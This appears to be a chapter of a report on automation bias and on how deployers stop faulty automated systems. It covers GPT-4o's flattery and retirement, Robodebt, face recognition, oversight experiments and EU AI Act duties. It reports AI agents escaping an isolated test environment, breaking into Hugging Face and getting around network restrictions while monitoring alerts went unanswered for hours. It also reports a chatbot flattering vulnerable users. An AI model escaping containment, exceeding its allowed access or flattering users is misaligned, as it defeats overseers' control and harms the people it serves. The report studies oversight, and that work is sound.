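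User ratings were a poor way to detect the chatbot's flattery, because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse. The people most at risk, such as those experiencing delusions, were perhaps the least likely to complain. Other people exposed the problem by posting absurd questions and the chatbot's admiring answers. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, received their debt notices individually, and for months each could believe that they alone had made a mistake.

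### Retiring GPT-4o

Restoring the previous version reduced the flattery but did not end it. In August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again, and on 13 February it removed the model from ChatGPT.

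OpenAI (2026) attributed the decision to improvements in newer models and to low demand, with only 0.1 per cent of users still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the demand, because most ChatGPT users do not pay and could not choose GPT-4o. The Decoder points out that even 0.1 per cent could be hundreds of thousands of people. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed somebody.

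Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o had their own evidence. One man told the Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI, which gave 15 days' notice, of breaking its promises about the model's lifespan and about giving plenty of notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the protest partly to the newer model's colder personality.

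Neither side had figures that could settle whether the model did more harm than good. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was long the main model of the most popular chatbot, so it would account for most of the cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. Its popularity would also increase the number of testimonies from people it helped. Only OpenAI could have compared users who had similar histories but used different models.

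OpenAI also withdrew the model only in part. Its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the model would remain available to developers through the company's API. Keeping developer access makes sense if the danger came from long personal conversations in ChatGPT, but a developer could build a companion chatbot on the same model.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

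In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by restricting its own research. This case differs from the others in this section because the systems were still in development, so stopping them did not deprive the public of a service. It also differs because the fault lay in the safeguards around the models, while the agents were, if anything, too good at pursuing their tasks.

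OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first response to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let this work resume piece by piece. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI reported great cost and delays, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

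The new rules gave staff 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert from the monitoring system was false. Otherwise, they were expected to stop the activity. Fortune (2026) also reported this rule.

A month later the arrangement failed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert. If that was a top-priority alert, they missed their own deadline by two hours. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

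OpenAI resumed training with no connection to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging. When it set AI agents to attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. The August repair had therefore left openings that a more thorough search could have found before the September incident.

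During the September pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it had political as well as technical reasons to look careful.

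OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) made some of these measures permanent. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Responses other than a pause can also be defensible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, considered a pause unnecessary because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, which may be why both pauses were short. Neither company stopped developing more powerful models.

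### Speed, harm and the way back

| System | From evidence to response | Who was harmed | Who could see the fault | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 10 years until Medicare stopped paying extra | Women with false alarms, insurers | Researchers with large samples | Easy: radiologists already read every image |
| Epic sepsis model | 16 months to a revised version | Patients, overburdened staff | Staff saw false alarms; misses needed a study | Easy: switch off the alerts |
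| Robodebt | Nearly 5 years | People on benefits | Government lawyers, tribunal members | Slow: staff had to check cases again |
| MiDAS | At most 22 months | Unemployed workers | Workers, then their lawyers | Hard: old system and many staff gone |
| GPT-4o update | 5 days | Users | Anyone with an account | Easy: previous version available |
| GPT-4o itself | About 10 months | Some vulnerable users | Families, doctors, OpenAI | Possible, but many users objected |
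| OpenAI training run | Two and a half hours | An outside company's service, slightly | OpenAI's monitoring staff | Nothing in public use |

The response times depend on what counts as the first evidence of a fault. If testers' unease counts, OpenAI was warned about the flattering update before releasing it. The Australian government responded to Robodebt's illegality at once, but only if nothing short of a court judgment counts as evidence. The table also compares responses that are not equally drastic, such as repairing a model and cancelling a debt scheme.

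Systems that were easy to stop were not always stopped quickly. CAD would have been among the simplest of these systems to stop, because radiologists could ignore its marks, yet it lasted longest. Its users earned money from it, and most of the harm fell on women who could not know that software had contributed to their false alarm. Michigan's hospital could switch off sepsis alerts just as easily, and did so quickly when they became a nuisance to its own staff.

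A visible fault did not always bring prompt action either. Robodebt's victims could see that their debts were wrong, and many said so publicly from early 2017. But they could not switch to another benefits agency, and the government took nearly three more years to stop the scheme. ChatGPT's users could leave for a competitor, so their complaints threatened OpenAI's income. Earlier researchers found the same contrast between consumer products and systems that institutions use on people.

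The two GPT-4o withdrawals are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they involved the same developer and product. OpenAI removed the April update within days but needed two attempts over six months to remove the model itself, even though the evidence of harm was more serious in the second case and included deaths and lawsuits. But hardly anyone had come to depend on an update that was less than a week old, while some people had been talking to GPT-4o for most of its 21 months.

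## Remedies tested and duties written into law

Researchers have tested several ways to help users catch more of a machine's mistakes. Legislators have mostly made oversight a legal duty, sometimes without evidence that people can perform it.

### Making people think before they see the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced a *cognitive forcing function*, an obstacle that made them give their own answer, click a button or wait 30 seconds before they saw the suggestion.

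| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | AI behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The obstacles cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. They also seem to have led people to reject some good advice. The bottom row is calculated from the other two, and its five-point loss could be due to chance. If that figure is right, obstacles raise accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. If people behaved the same way with a tool that errs 2 per cent of the time, the obstacles would lower accuracy by four or five points. They might still be worthwhile in police work, where a false match can do much more harm than a missed one.

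If British police waited 30 seconds in each of their 25,000 monthly searches, they would lose only about 208 hours a month in total. Staff objections may be a bigger obstacle than the lost time because, when the AI was wrong, people did worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A deployer that chooses an interface by asking users which one they prefer may therefore pick the one that encourages the most over-reliance.

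Buçinca and colleagues concluded that obstacles mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers in identifying the right ingredient rose from 8 to 29 per cent among those people and from 9 to 26 per cent among the rest. The second group failed to show a significant gain only when the researchers also required the best replacement.

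Other tests had worse results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of obstacle failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The review *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that such measures can even make automation bias worse.

A more selective approach is to slow people down only when they are likely to defer too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments in which forced pauses when users' trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not make users more willing to accept good advice. A police force would find it hard to time pauses this way because it would need to know how much each detective trusted the software at that moment. Detectives might also rate their trust lower if they knew that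 high ratings led to delays.

An AI system can also withhold its predictions when they are uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians judged three cases alone and six with AI input. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from the AI's errors overall, but clinicians then missed more of the conditions they were looking for, perhaps because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. In cancer screening, the additional missed cases could outweigh the benefit.

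### Explanations and warnings

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested whether explanations help people spot an AI's bad advice, since bad advice should come with bad reasons. More than 1,500 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

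The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easier to see. The researchers also tried showing an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often but were no more accurate, perhaps because doubting an answer did not help them find a better one.

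In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

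Highlighted paths made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes. They reduced it in 50-by-50 mazes, where finding the way alone was hard but following a line was easy. Written directions ("left, up, right") for the medium mazes did not help, because people had to trace them square by square. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. These results are good evidence for the cost model, although the participants had little reason besides the money to care about mazes.

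No explanation of a face match can be as easy to check as a line through a wall. Software could highlight the eyes and jaw that produced a high similarity score, but an innocent lookalike would have similar features, so the explanation would be just as convincing for a false match. Software might therefore do more good by displaying facts that the algorithm did not use. In Angela Lipps's case, a detective could have quickly read a note under the photograph saying that the candidate lived 1,200 miles away.

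The way software presents its result also affects people's judgement. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people who saw only "match" or "no match" were as accurate as people who saw a similarity score, but they leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Scores can also mislead. In Robert Dillon's case, a sergeant made a weak lead sound nearly certain by reporting a "93% match".

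Warnings can also come from other AI models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

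The trial tested both warnings together, so either could have produced the gain. The physicians may also have deferred to the traffic light instead of thinking harder about the case. Deferring still helps while the light is accurate, but the three other models may miss the same errors as the chatbot. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could then do more harm than no light.

### Training and accountability

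Skitka also tested training in the flight experiment with 144 students, by giving them one of three sets of instructions.

| Instructions before the flight | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| You must check, and people tend to over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better. Its members followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than the first group, but they still followed more than two in five. Neither ordering people to check nor adding the word "Verify" to each message had a reliable effect. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to check when an instruction is missing.

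The physicians tested by Qazi and colleagues had taken an AI course, but wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

Holding people accountable might work where instructions do not. *Check the box!* defines accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision, and responsibility as the duty to carry out the task. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance in a simulator, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more careful, but careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Accountability did improve students' performance in a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited in a thesis by Wilkins. Professional pilots may already feel so accountable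 for an aircraft that an experimenter can add little.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, recruitment, education and medicine. The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

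For software that identifies people from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14(5) also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate. The word "separately" is important, because Howard and colleagues found that a human's label sways people as much as a computer's. But even two people who never speak to each other may fall for the same resemblance. Suppose that half of the lookalikes in a search would fool nine reviewers out of ten, and the other half one in ten. A single reviewer accepts 50 per cent of the lookalikes. Two reviewers both accept

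0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41,

or 41 per cent, instead of the 25 per cent that one would expect if their errors were unrelated.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and to monitor how the system performs. A deployer with reason to think the system may present a risk, even when staff use it as instructed, must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and must suspend its use. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

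This duty addresses several of the reasons for inaction described earlier. A deployer breaks the law if it merely waits, or if it fixes the fault without telling anyone. If British police had been subject to the Act in 2024, and if bias in their face search counted as a risk, they would have had to inform the authorities more than a year before the data protection regulator found out. However, the duty applies only when a deployer has reason to suspect a risk, and a deployer that monitors badly may never have one.

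Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. They would have taken effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in policing and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

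A system already in use when the duties take effect is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, although special rules cover systems intended for public authorities. A company may therefore have a reason to avoid thoroughly repairing an old recruitment tool, because the repair could bring the tool under the Act.

The amending law also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures that support this, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

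### The Kentucky ruling and Britain's planned regulator

American courts have also begun to set limits. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, when he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

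At this stage, the judge also denied the detective *qualified immunity*, which protects American officials from being sued personally unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not establish what happened or bind other federal judges. According to the lawsuit, the department's own policy already said that a match was only a lead, so the ruling matters mainly because it makes it possible to enforce such a rule against an individual.

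Personal liability gives a detective more reason to check the output. In the earlier example, a check took 10 minutes and 2 per cent of outputs were wrong, so checking was worthwhile only if an error took up at least 500 minutes of the user's time, and it took up only 100. If one error in 30 led to a lawsuit that took up 200 hours of the detective's time, lawsuits would add an average of 400 minutes per error, bringing the total to 500. If the city pays the damages and provides the lawyers, the ruling may influence the city more than the detective.

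The word "uncorroborated" leaves unclear whether a witness's choice from a line-up is enough. Many officers would call it corroboration, but it is not enough under Detroit's settlement. The Kentucky ruling, as reported, does not settle the question.

A proposed British law would create an independent body with the power to pause police deployments of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police would have to show, through independent tests, that their technology does not discriminate by age, sex or race. Respondents to a public consultation also wanted regular audits and penalties for deliberate misuse.

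The regulator would need better information than many police forces now collect, since most could not show that they had done their required audits. A power limited to live street cameras would not cover the national database search.

### Does a duty to oversee protect faulty systems?

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they require people to do things they cannot reliably do, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Governments can then defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to its human supervisor, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both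 to public review before adopting the algorithm.

Good evidence supports the claim about human ability. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five more face-matching experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people with a very accurate aid again did worse than the aid would have done alone. In Michigan, staff approved thousands of MiDAS's false accusations.

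The claim about legitimacy is harder to prove. Officials do use human review as a defence, as the Home Office did for the national face search. But showing that oversight rules keep bad systems in use would require evidence that the same officials would have stopped using them without that defence. They might have defended the systems another way, such as by citing the number of criminals caught.

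In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend oversight that organisations design deliberately. They accept that bad oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They propose three layers, in which one person corrects single outputs as they appear, another watches for patterns across many outputs and can have the system retrained, and a compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. Each needs enough knowledge to recognise a problem and enough power to act on it. They would judge the whole arrangement by whether it reduces harm.

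Gaube and colleagues propose a framework rather than report a trial, and they acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, which is better evidence that oversight can work, at least where users have information that the tool lacks.

Green and the defenders of oversight disagree mainly about who should have to prove what human reviewers can do. A deployer could settle much of this by testing its own reviewers. If a police force planted 50 false candidates among real ones and its operators rejected 40, the true rate at which they reject false candidates would probably lie between 67 and 89 per cent. The force could then estimate how many false matches would get through. Without such a test, people told that a human checks every match cannot infer how many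 errors the check removes.

### Which duties have evidence behind them

| Duty | Who must act | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Know about over-reliance | User | One experiment: fewer wrong instructions followed, no fewer missed events |
| Check every output | User | No reliable effect in the same experiment |
| Corroborate a match before an arrest | User | Many police departments broke their own policies |
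| Have two people check | Deployer | Pairs did no better than individuals in simulated flights |
| Fix or end a system by a set date | Deployer | Some US federal agencies reported stopping uses |
| Suspend a system that presents a risk | Deployer | None yet under the EU Act |

More experiments have tested duties on users, and the results are mostly discouraging. The interventions that worked best changed what users saw or when they saw it, and only a deployer or developer can make those changes. Legally requiring radiologists to stay alert may therefore achieve less than requiring hospitals to buy software with a better display.

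The best evidence for placing duties on deployers comes from the April 2026 deadline for US federal agencies. At least one department reported pausing or ending every use that did not meet the requirements. But nobody compared these agencies with similar ones that had no deadline, and agencies could avoid the duty by reclassifying a system. Penalties that come later do less to end a system's use. The order against Rite Aid, for example, came more than three years after the company had stopped using the system.

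### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a risky system but does not set an error rate at which they must do so. A deployer could set its own before switching the system on. Gaube and colleagues include performance thresholds chosen in advance among the benchmarks that overseers can use. Under a *preset stopping rule*, crossing the threshold also triggers a suspension without a new debate.

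The limit can come from the same calculation that justified the purchase. In the earlier example, a police force gained 1,000 hours a year from 50 leads and spent 200 running the system. Each pursuit of an innocent person took 310 hours of the officers' and that person's time combined. Two such pursuits a year leave a net benefit of 180 hours, but a third produces a net loss of 130, so the force should stop using the system when it finds the third.

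Most deployers will have to estimate errors from a sample. Suppose a force would tolerate an error rate of 2 per cent among accepted matches but not 10 per cent, and an auditor can establish which matches were wrong.

| Rule | Chance of suspension if 2% are wrong | Chance of suspension if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audit 100 matches, suspend at six errors | 1.5% | 94% |
| Audit 10 matches, suspend at one error | 18% | 65% |

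The first rule works well and the second badly, so small forces would need to pool their audits. Even under the first rule, a tolerable system has about a 17 per cent chance of at least one needless suspension in a year if the force applies the rule every month. A short suspension while somebody audits another few hundred matches would limit the damage.

Such a rule should help most when delay comes from pride or from gradual acceptance of more errors. Managers set the limit before they have a failure to defend, and the tolerated error rate cannot creep up after each harmless incident unless somebody openly changes it. The rule does little if the deployer sets the limit far too high or measures the wrong thing. A limit on average errors would have missed the bias in the British face search, because the false positives fell mainly on a few groups. Those police forces also had a real complaint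 about lost leads, so a sensible rule would state in advance how many correct matches they were prepared to lose.

Staff must also be able to act on the rule in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for urgent alerts did not prevent a delay of two and a half hours in September 2026. Where people have come to depend on a system, as the Polish doctors may have, the deployer needs a way to do the work without it. Otherwise, managers will find reasons to ignore the limit.

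No one seems to have tested directly whether organisations with preset limits stop sooner. Researchers could do so by adapting the experiment suggested earlier, in which small groups choose a tool and then receive reports of its errors. Half of the groups would write down a limit before the first report. If those groups abandoned a bad tool no sooner than the others, or raised the limit when they reached it, there would be little reason to expect preset limits to work better in a police force or a hospital.
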